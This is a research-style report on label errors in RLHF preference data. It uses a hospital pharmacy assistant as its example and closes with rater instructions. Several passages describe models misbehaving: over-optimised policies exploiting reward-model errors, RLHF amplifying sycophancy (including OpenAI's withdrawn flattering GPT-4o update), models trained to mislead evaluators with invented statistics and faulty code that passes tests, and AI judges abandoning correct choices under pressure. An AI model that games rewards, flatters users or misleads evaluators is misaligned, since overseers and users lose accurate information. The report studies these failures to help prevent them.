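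Wu trained two reward models, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of its labels, and measured both accuracy and score gaps. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. The formula predicts halving at 25% error or less, depending on the initial size of the gaps, so the larger model's gap shrank somewhat more slowly than predicted. The 33% figure comes from a fitted curve, because Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

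Accuracy barely moved over the same range. In the smaller model, though, many individual choices changed:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test comparisons on which the model changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10% error, the model went from right to wrong on about 6% of the test comparisons and from wrong to right on about 5%, so most of the changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Some may be ordinary variation between training runs. A hospital would still want to know whether any of the new mistakes concerned a dangerous dose, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

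The reward models also relied more on length as labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

These results seem to conflict mainly because the researchers measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Random error tends to preserve that order, but it shrinks the gap between the scores even when the order is right. The win rate of a trained policy depends on both the order and the gap, and on whether there are enough labels to make up for the errors. A developer can therefore see stable accuracy while the reward model's scores become worse at showing which faults matter most. None of the three studies measured rare, dangerous failures.

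Studies also disagree about how much harm errors do on close pairs, in which the two answers have similar scores. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest score gaps or those with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test comparisons. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact and changed 23% of choices. But Gao, Alon and Metzler had found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than errors spread evenly.

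The likely explanation is that their simulated rater at worst guessed on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the closest 30%. Guesses give the model no information, but consistently reversed labels teach it to prefer the worse answer. Tired pharmacists probably behave more like the simulated rater, unless they share a habit such as choosing the longer answer. Close pairs still need careful raters, because two answers that differ only in a decimal point may look almost identical to a reward model but have very different consequences for a patient.

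### Wrong labels that raters do not notice

Wu tested whether asking raters to explain their choices would catch wrong labels. Fifty online workers each judged 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF. After four of the comparisons, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer the worker had rejected and described it as the worker's choice.

The workers objected in only 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. In 21% of cases, the worker's explanation described the answer Wu had swapped in. One worker had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of a substitute that called Lucifer itself a planet. In another 35%, the explanation fitted the original choice, but the worker didn't object.

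This means that a written explanation may fail to reveal a label that software has reversed. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since the workers had made their real choices before the swap. Wu describes a real software fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, where a scoring bug affected the preferred answer in nearly half the examples and went unnoticed for months after release.

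The result may not apply to pharmacists. The workers judged short texts on unfamiliar subjects, and the page showed only one answer when it asked for reasons. A pharmacist who had just looked up a dose would probably notice a different dose. Wu's workers agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance, which is more worrying for the quality of the data.

AI judges had a different weakness, in that some accepted false claims about which answer they had chosen. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers in 200 comparisons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some had relied on their own written reasons to catch it. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although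 six models still caught nearly every false claim.

Wu also told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. But if a developer challenges an AI judge's choice and records the reply, the label may reflect the challenge more than the quality of the answers.

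### How over-optimisation exploits the errors

Wrong labels cause errors in the reward model's scores, and over-optimisation exploits those errors. The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers is dangerous and, because of an error in the reward model, scores higher than any safe answer. If the assistant generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that it returns a dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999^N. This is 0.1% with one answer, 1.6% with 16, and 6.2% with 64. Generating 64 answers instead of one therefore makes a dangerous answer about 60 times as likely, even though the reward model would judge almost every ordinary comparison correctly.

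Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. They too used a large reward model as the truth, and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

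true score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models learned almost nothing. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help, but collecting four times as many did. The penalty for drifting had much the same effect as stopping training early. Nor does DPO avoid the problem by leaving out the reward model: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

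Ordinary noise explains only part of this. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing the highest score partly selects for noise. When both follow a normal distribution, the share of a rise in score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the rise is real. But under these conditions quality never falls, so the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed must involve other kinds of error.

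Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* how different kinds of scoring error affect best-of-N selection. If very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, selection keeps improving as N grows. If they are more common, an extreme score eventually has almost no relation to quality, and the selected answer is on average no better than one picked at random. If the errors are largest for bad answers, selection can do worse than random. This last case would be the most dangerous for the pharmacy, since a few badly overrated answers would be enough to cause it.

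Gui and colleagues then tested 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. For three models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program less often than picking one at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of the three had 340 billion parameters, so even a large model can fail this way. Ranking accuracy was almost as good at predicting which combinations would fail as the measure that Gui and colleagues designed. Low accuracy is therefore a useful warning, but a model that ranks answers accurately may still be unsafe.

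The scores from Wu's reward models provided no such warning. Wu had each model choose among up to 64 answers and judged the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and vanished at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Yet even the models trained on those labels gave their own selections higher scores as the number of answers increased. The developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality, such as pharmacists' checks, to decide when to stop.

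More comparisons let the developer optimise further, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain in average quality grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed from the starting model. The paper tested how the gain depends on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The pattern held, though less neatly, when random error reversed about a third of the labels.

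In the simplest form of this law, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. The permitted divergence should also grow only with the logarithm of M, since allowing more risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many routine comparisons would therefore improve the pharmacy assistant's average quality only slightly. The developer would probably do better to spend the money on finding dangerous answers and having pharmacists check the labels on those answers with particular care.

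## Errors that most raters share

Errors that most raters share reverse the training signal, whereas random errors weaken it. If most pharmacists prefer a dangerous answer to a safe one, the reward model learns to score the dangerous answer higher, and more ratings of the same kind reinforce the mistake. Professionals can easily make the same errors because they learned from the same textbooks, work under the same time pressure and see the same two answers on the screen.

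### When a majority vote makes labels worse

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, judge a comparison, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when more than half of them err:

P(majority wrong) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. For three raters at 20% error, this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%.

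| Raters | Majority wrong if each errs 20% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate when each rater errs less than half the time, and less accurate when each errs more than half the time. A better overall average can hide worse labels on some comparisons. Suppose pharmacists err 60% of the time on a difficult class of comparisons that makes up 5% of the data, and 20% of the time on the rest. Going from one pharmacist to eleven cuts the overall share of wrong labels from 22% to about 5%. But labels on the difficult class become less accurate, and that class accounts for more than three-quarters of the wrong labels that remain.

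Training then magnifies the error. If 60% of labels favour a dangerous answer, the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41, in favour of that answer. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of giving it by about 7.6. A starting model that gives the dangerous answer once in 100 times on such questions would give it about 7 times in 100 after training. If the developer instead trains on the majority label from three pharmacists, the model would give it about 18 times in 100, or about 73 times with eleven pharmacists.

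Measuring agreement between raters does not detect errors that most of them share. If 90% of raters make the same mistake, two raters chosen at random agree 82% of the time, as often as they would if 90% were right.

### Length and confident tone

A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, orderly and confidently worded, but checking its accuracy takes work. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so preferring them is a reasonable shortcut that sometimes fails. Trusting a confident tone is a similar shortcut. A colleague who is unsure of a dose will usually say so, but a language model can state any dose in the same assured tone. A pharmacist might therefore rate three paragraphs on kidney function and bleeding risk that end with the wrong dose of enoxaparin above a short, correct answer.

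Raters can strongly prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, this preference was strongest among human raters in Hindi, who chose the longer answer in 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. Some of those answers probably were more relevant, so the figure is not an error rate.

Even clinicians' preferences are not a good measure of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries. The clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which models had written them, and also graded answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A grade of −1 or below meant the answer was misleading or unsafe. GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked first by preference, received such a grade for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which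 ranked second from last. The models did not all answer the same questions, so we can't tell from these figures which is safer.

In the individual comparisons, length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. This doesn't prove that good presentation misled them, since an answer that leaves out a warning is both incomplete and less safe. But a developer who records only the choice loses safety information that the same clinician could have given. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing the label whenever a clinician prefers an answer but grades it lower on harmlessness or accuracy.

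Simply penalising length can backfire. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some models whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. Developers should therefore test their reward models both on pairs where the correct answer is longer and on pairs where it is shorter.

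### Agreement with the user's stated view

Raters may reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, because agreement seems supportive or because they hold the same mistaken view. For example, a pharmacist might write, "I'm giving this patient 80 mg of enoxaparin every twelve hours, which should be fine." If the patient's kidneys are severely impaired, the assistant should object.

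Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a particular false belief. For the ideal policy, the chance changes by

p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, m_correct is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. If agreeing answers always score 0.4 points higher than correcting ones and β is 0.2, a model that agreed 10% of the time before training agrees about 45% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time rises to about 0.7%. Good pharmacological knowledge in the starting model therefore gives real but incomplete protection.

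When training pressure is weak, whether the model shifts towards agreement or correction depends on the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.1. Training would then slightly favour correction, even though most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse this result.

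Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, choosing the best-scoring of N answers produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others.

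Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is β × log(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if that is negative. In the example above, it is 0.4 points. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and answers that agree with them. A hospital can detect some false beliefs by comparing the dose in a question with its dosing guide.

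They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update fits that suspicion. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies in their own conversations. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions.

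The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. A trial that measures users' approval is a poor check on a model trained to win that approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

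### Errors too costly to check

Raters miss some errors because they don't have time to find them. A lawyer who has ten minutes to compare two memos may not look up every case they cite, and an invented case can fit the argument better than any real one. A pharmacist has to check the dosing guide to catch a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph. If most raters skip these checks, most will make the same mistake.

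*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The reward for answering questions came from a model trained either on general chat preferences or on judgements of similar answers. The reward for programming depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students tended to write simple tests themselves.

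| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the students' tests. If all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority vote of three evaluators in the second row would have accepted 37% of them before training and 72% afterwards.

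The experiment had serious flaws, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined its code and found that the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The language model could therefore learn to sound convincing but could rarely learn to answer correctly.

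Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions.

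The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But its human ratings show that people can miss more errors after a model is trained to be persuasive, and a hospital could easily repeat the flaw in the training setup. If the assistant answers from the dosing guide but the reward model is given only the question and the answer, training can reward a plausible dose over the correct one. The raters, the assistant and the reward model should all have the relevant passage.

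Later work points to the same gap between approval and benefit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model standing in for customers. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, who could learn about the products' features only by asking the assistant.

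| Training feedback | Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Satisfaction afterwards | Regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so the developer could not have used it to tell which assistant gave better advice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF also made models more indifferent to the truth, but it used models from the same research, so it is not independent confirmation. For the pharmacy, the nearest equivalent to seeing the outcome is to have raters look up the dose before they choose. AI critics that point out possible errors may also make checking easier.

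Raters' expectations affect how much they check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but did not make human advisers more persuasive. A pharmacist who has just read forty correct answers may check the next one less carefully.

Raters may also share a false belief about what the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's preferences by changing what they believed about the system's abilities. If pharmacists wrongly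 assume that the assistant can see a patient's kidney results, they may prefer a response that gives a dose immediately over one that first asks about kidney function. The developer should tell raters exactly what information the assistant has.

### Judgements made up on the spot

People also answer questions they have no settled view on. They form a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind and may then defend it sincerely, as Wu's workers did even with choices they had not made. Wording that every rater sees can push them all in the same direction. For example, raters might accept an answer that says 99% of patients avoid serious bleeding but reject one that says 1% suffer it.

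Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in two public data sets with ratings out of 100 in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one data set, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, raters judged how harmful requests were, and one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. When the same rater scored two requests with equivalent meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

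These inconsistencies did not cancel out. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer that treats all raters alike could therefore end up with a more permissive model than its most consistent raters would want.

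But a rater can be consistent without being accurate. A rater who scores everything near 100 is highly consistent and also finds everything harmful, which could account for part of the difference between the groups. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so cheating and carelessness don't fully explain them, and personal characteristics explained little of the variation.

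### When judgements are stable

One could object that professionals rarely judge greetings or abstract questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that judgements are probably stable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already hold a view and can express it without distortion. They add that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

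*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons and, separately, 1,539 assessments with rubrics. Combined by task, the comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The rubric assessments had a correlation of only 0.15 and took more than twice as long.

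The lawyers' individual comparisons matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, but combining them removed most of the errors, as expected if the errors were random. However, the quality levels came from different prompts to the language model. If those prompts also made the better answers longer or more polished, lawyers who merely preferred such answers would have produced much the same ranking, so the ranking alone can't establish that they were judging legal quality.

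A professional judgement is most likely to be stable when an accepted standard settles it and the rater has the time and documents to apply that standard.

| Field | Likely to be stable | Likely to depend on wording or mood |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Whether a dose matches the hospital's guide | How cautious to be about a use the guide does not cover |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists and supports the argument | Whether advice to a client is too timid |
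| Finance | Whether a figure matches the accounts | How prominently to present a remote risk |
| Engineering | Whether a load calculation includes the required safety factor | Whether extra strength is worth its cost |

Programs or rubrics can handle many of the stable judgements in the table, which leaves comparisons for differences that a professional can easily see but that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether an answer puts an urgent warning where a reader could miss it. The hospital should set a policy for the judgements in the last column before asking raters to make them, so that raters have a standard to apply.

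## Setting the question and choosing the raters

If the developer asks only which of two answers is better, each pharmacist has to decide alone whether a missing warning matters more than a confusing layout. The labels then mix the hospital's standard with the raters' own. The developer can prevent much of this by defining "better" in short instructions and choosing raters with the knowledge, time and documents to follow them.

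Developers have sometimes left the question open on purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how Anthropic, when collecting its early data, mostly let crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The company hoped that data from a large, varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked data set. DeepMind instead asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". An open question makes sense for a developer that wants to learn what the public likes, but a hospital already has a standard for most doses and needs raters to apply it.

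### Four ways to ask

| Format | What the rater records | What it costs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | Which answer is better | Reading both answers | How much better, why, and whether either is acceptable |
| Graded scale | Which answer is better and by how much | Teaching all raters to use the grades alike | Why, and whether either is acceptable |
| Absolute score | How good each answer is, say from 1 to 5 | Keeping each rater's standard steady over many hours | Differences between answers with the same score |
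| Rubric criteria | Whether an answer meets each item on a list | Expert time to write the list, and rater time to work through it | Anything not on the list |

The usual argument for comparisons, which Yang and colleagues trace to work by Thurstone in 1927, is that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can score one thing alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's data, each judged by two people. The 33 raters, all on a graduate computer science course, scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. Choosing in pairs was no more reliable. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the graded choices.

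But the format did change the labels. A person's choice between two answers matched the order of their own scores only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the person reversed the order, and in the other 28% they had a preference in one format and none in the other. The items that divided people most overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. An item can therefore look ambiguous because of how the developer asked about it. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their result applies best to raters who have no written standard.

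Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding seems to conflict with the legal study by Yang and colleagues, in which lawyers recovered an intended order of quality far better through comparisons than through rubrics. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev measured whether raters agreed with one another, while Yang and colleagues combined many judgements and checked them against an order fixed in advance. Comparisons could recover that order better than rubrics without producing more agreement between raters.

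Asking raters how much better one response is adds less information than it seems to. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's public data set, Wang and colleagues offered six grades, which let raters call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Raters managed by one contractor, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while those managed by another, Translated, clustered around "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the contractors trained raters differently or that Translated's prompts were easier. The instructions also allowed "much better" for either a major mistake or a major difference in readability, so that grade doesn't necessarily mean the other response was dangerous.

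Developers can use rubrics to see exactly where an answer failed, and a hospital can audit them later. Yang and colleagues warn of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of the work influences the marks on each criterion.

Combining formats makes sense for the pharmacy assistant. Raters can answer two yes-or-no questions about each response, one on safety and one on accuracy, and then pick the better one. The safety question records severity more clearly than a grade would.

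### Ties, rejections and written reasons

People expressed no preference in 20% of their judgements when Dsouza and Kovatchev gave them that option. Forcing a choice does little harm if raters guess, but more if they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer when in doubt. NVIDIA gave raters no tie option and told them to lean slightly towards the shorter answer when two seemed equal. That rule counters the common preference for length, but it also trains the model to be brief. An explicit "no difference" option avoids this side effect, but the usual training method can't use the items raters mark that way.

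A "neither" option needs a clear threshold. NVIDIA reserved it for pairs in which both answers deserved an overall score of 1 or 2 out of 5. On such a scale, a well-written answer with a misplaced decimal point might get a 3, too high for "neither". The hospital should base the option on safety alone, so that raters reject both answers whenever neither is safe to act on.

Written reasons take a lot of time. NVIDIA's full task asked for 50 to 250 words on each answer and another 10 to 50 on the choice, or between 110 and 550 words per item. But the reasons help the developer learn what raters paid attention to. Raters mentioned accuracy or completeness in about half of the short reasons, clarity or structure in half, and length in a third. In science subjects, the share mentioning accuracy rose to 62%. A fluent reason doesn't prove that the label is right, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices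 showed. Pharmacists should therefore give a reason that a colleague can check, such as the correct dose and the section of the guide that contains it, instead of writing that one answer "is more accurate".

### Which faults come first

NVIDIA's raters chose between answers, gave separate scores for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as failing to address a false premise in the question.

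Asking raters more questions doesn't always produce more information. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts judge supportive conversations using four sets of questions from earlier research and their own work. One set asked separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' scores on eight of its nine questions overlapped so heavily that the researchers doubted the value of asking them all. Raters can more easily separate safety from clarity, especially if they judge safety before choosing between the answers.

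Raters also need to know which faults matter most. NVIDIA told its raters to put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy. That order is reasonable for general chat but wrong for a pharmacy, where the worst answer is one that does exactly what the user asked but gets the dose wrong.

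NVIDIA also told raters to weigh the effect of mistakes rather than count them, a rule that carries over well to professional work. On the question of who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the right team but the wrong date and city is better than one that names the wrong team and gets the rest right. Similarly, a wrong dose is worse than two slips in describing how a drug works.

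### An instruction sheet for the pharmacy assistant

The developer's instructions could fit on one page:

> The user is a hospital pharmacist who may act on the answer at once. The assistant has the question and the dosing guide passage shown on your screen, but cannot see the patient's records. Work out the correct dose from the guide before you read the answers. For each answer, mark whether following it could cause serious harm. Mark "yes" if it gives a dangerous drug, dose or frequency, accepts a dangerous assumption in the question, or gives a dose that could be dangerous depending on a fact the question leaves out. Also mark whether every statement in the answer is correct. Then choose "A is better", "B is better", "no difference" or "neither is safe". Always prefer a safe answer to a harmful one, however well written the harmful one is. If both are safe, prefer the more accurate one,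 then the one a busy pharmacist could use sooner. Length does not count in itself. Give your reason in one sentence and cite the section of the guide. If the guide does not cover the question, or you cannot decide whether an answer could cause serious harm, send the item to the senior pharmacist instead of guessing. You may use the guide and the hospital's drug references, but not a chatbot.

Suppose the question is, "What is the treatment dose of enoxaparin for an 80 kg patient?" Answer A gives 80 mg every twelve hours and explains which blood tests to order. Answer B is only a request for the patient's kidney function. One pharmacist might choose A because it is right for most patients and any colleague would know to check the kidneys. Another might choose B because A would be dangerous for a patient with severely impaired kidneys. Without instructions, their disagreement would look like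 an honest difference of opinion.

B wins under step 2 because A gives a dose that could be dangerous depending on a missing fact, which counts as harmful. If A had added "provided the kidneys are not severely impaired", both answers would be safe, and A would win because a pharmacist could use it sooner. A hospital could reasonably choose the opposite rule and trust its pharmacists to check kidney function themselves.

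### Whole pieces of work and single criteria

Professionals may agree far more about narrow questions than about broad ones, as two tests of AI models on professional work illustrate.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations. Professionals in the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more finished pieces of work without being told who or what had made them. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which every task has a rubric, with 71 criteria on average. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently marked one AI model's work as passing or failing each selected criterion.

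| | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which piece of work is better? | Does this work meet this criterion? |
| Agreement between two professionals | 71% | 99.8% |
| Main use of expert time | Over an hour per comparison | 3 to 8 hours to build each task and its rubric |

Both teams used the same formula for agreement. In GDPval, where ties were possible, a tie against a win counted as half an agreement.

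The rating tasks differed, so the gap in agreement doesn't show that Google's experts were better. GDPval's professionals weighed accuracy together with structure, style, format and relevance, and many of the pieces they compared were close in quality. They agreed more when judging weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In MKA, each criterion states the expected value or property, so a rater only has to look for it. Singh and colleagues themselves write that near-unanimous agreement is to be expected from such objective checks.

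The researchers also filtered the criteria before measuring agreement. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and they kept only those weighted 3 or more, to concentrate on substantive requirements. Criteria weighted 1 or 2 make up 48% of the full set, and agreement on them could be lower. On high-scoring tasks, they also removed redundant checks that the work had passed. This probably didn't inflate the measured agreement, since obvious passes are easy to agree on.

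The rubrics leave out more than the filter does. An expert had already decided what each task required, and a second expert had reviewed the task. The 99.8% figure doesn't measure whether a different expert would have chosen the same criteria or weighted them the same way. It also doesn't cover faults that nobody foresaw, or show whether a professional would sign work that passes every check. For the pharmacy assistant, almost any two pharmacists would agree on whether an answer says "80 mg once a day", but they could disagree about whether it puts the bleeding warning where a colleague would notice it.

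The formats also use professionals' time differently. GDPval needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model tested, or about 2,000 hours of professional time per model. A rubric takes hours to write, but the developer can reuse it on every later version of the assistant. Comparisons, however, give the developer reasons it hadn't thought to ask for. From the written justifications, Patwardhan and colleagues learned that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they tested lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions.

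### Where expertise improves labels

Experts have a clear advantage when a judgement depends on knowledge that the answer doesn't supply. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete, and they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. Both patterns are tentative because there were so few raters, but a developer couldn't have used the lay ratings to tell which model was more accurate.

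Experts can also be more consistent, provided the question is clear. Kumar and colleagues compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations. The experts agreed well on whether a reply offered practical advice, which is visible in the text (kappa 0.77). They agreed poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings, which has to be inferred (kappa 0.29). Clear questions helped the crowdworkers much less. Across the 21 questions, agreement among the experts correlated at only 0.17 with agreement between the crowdworkers and the experts. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read detailed guidelines.

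Expertise doesn't settle questions that divide a profession. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes content, suicide and self-harm. On one factor, professional boundaries, the reliability coefficient was 0.087, meaning only about 9% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The paper attributes much of the rest to the experts' different frameworks, and says that averaging their ratings gives a label none of them would have chosen. Adding more experts wouldn't fix this, so the hospital would have to choose a framework and write it into the instructions.

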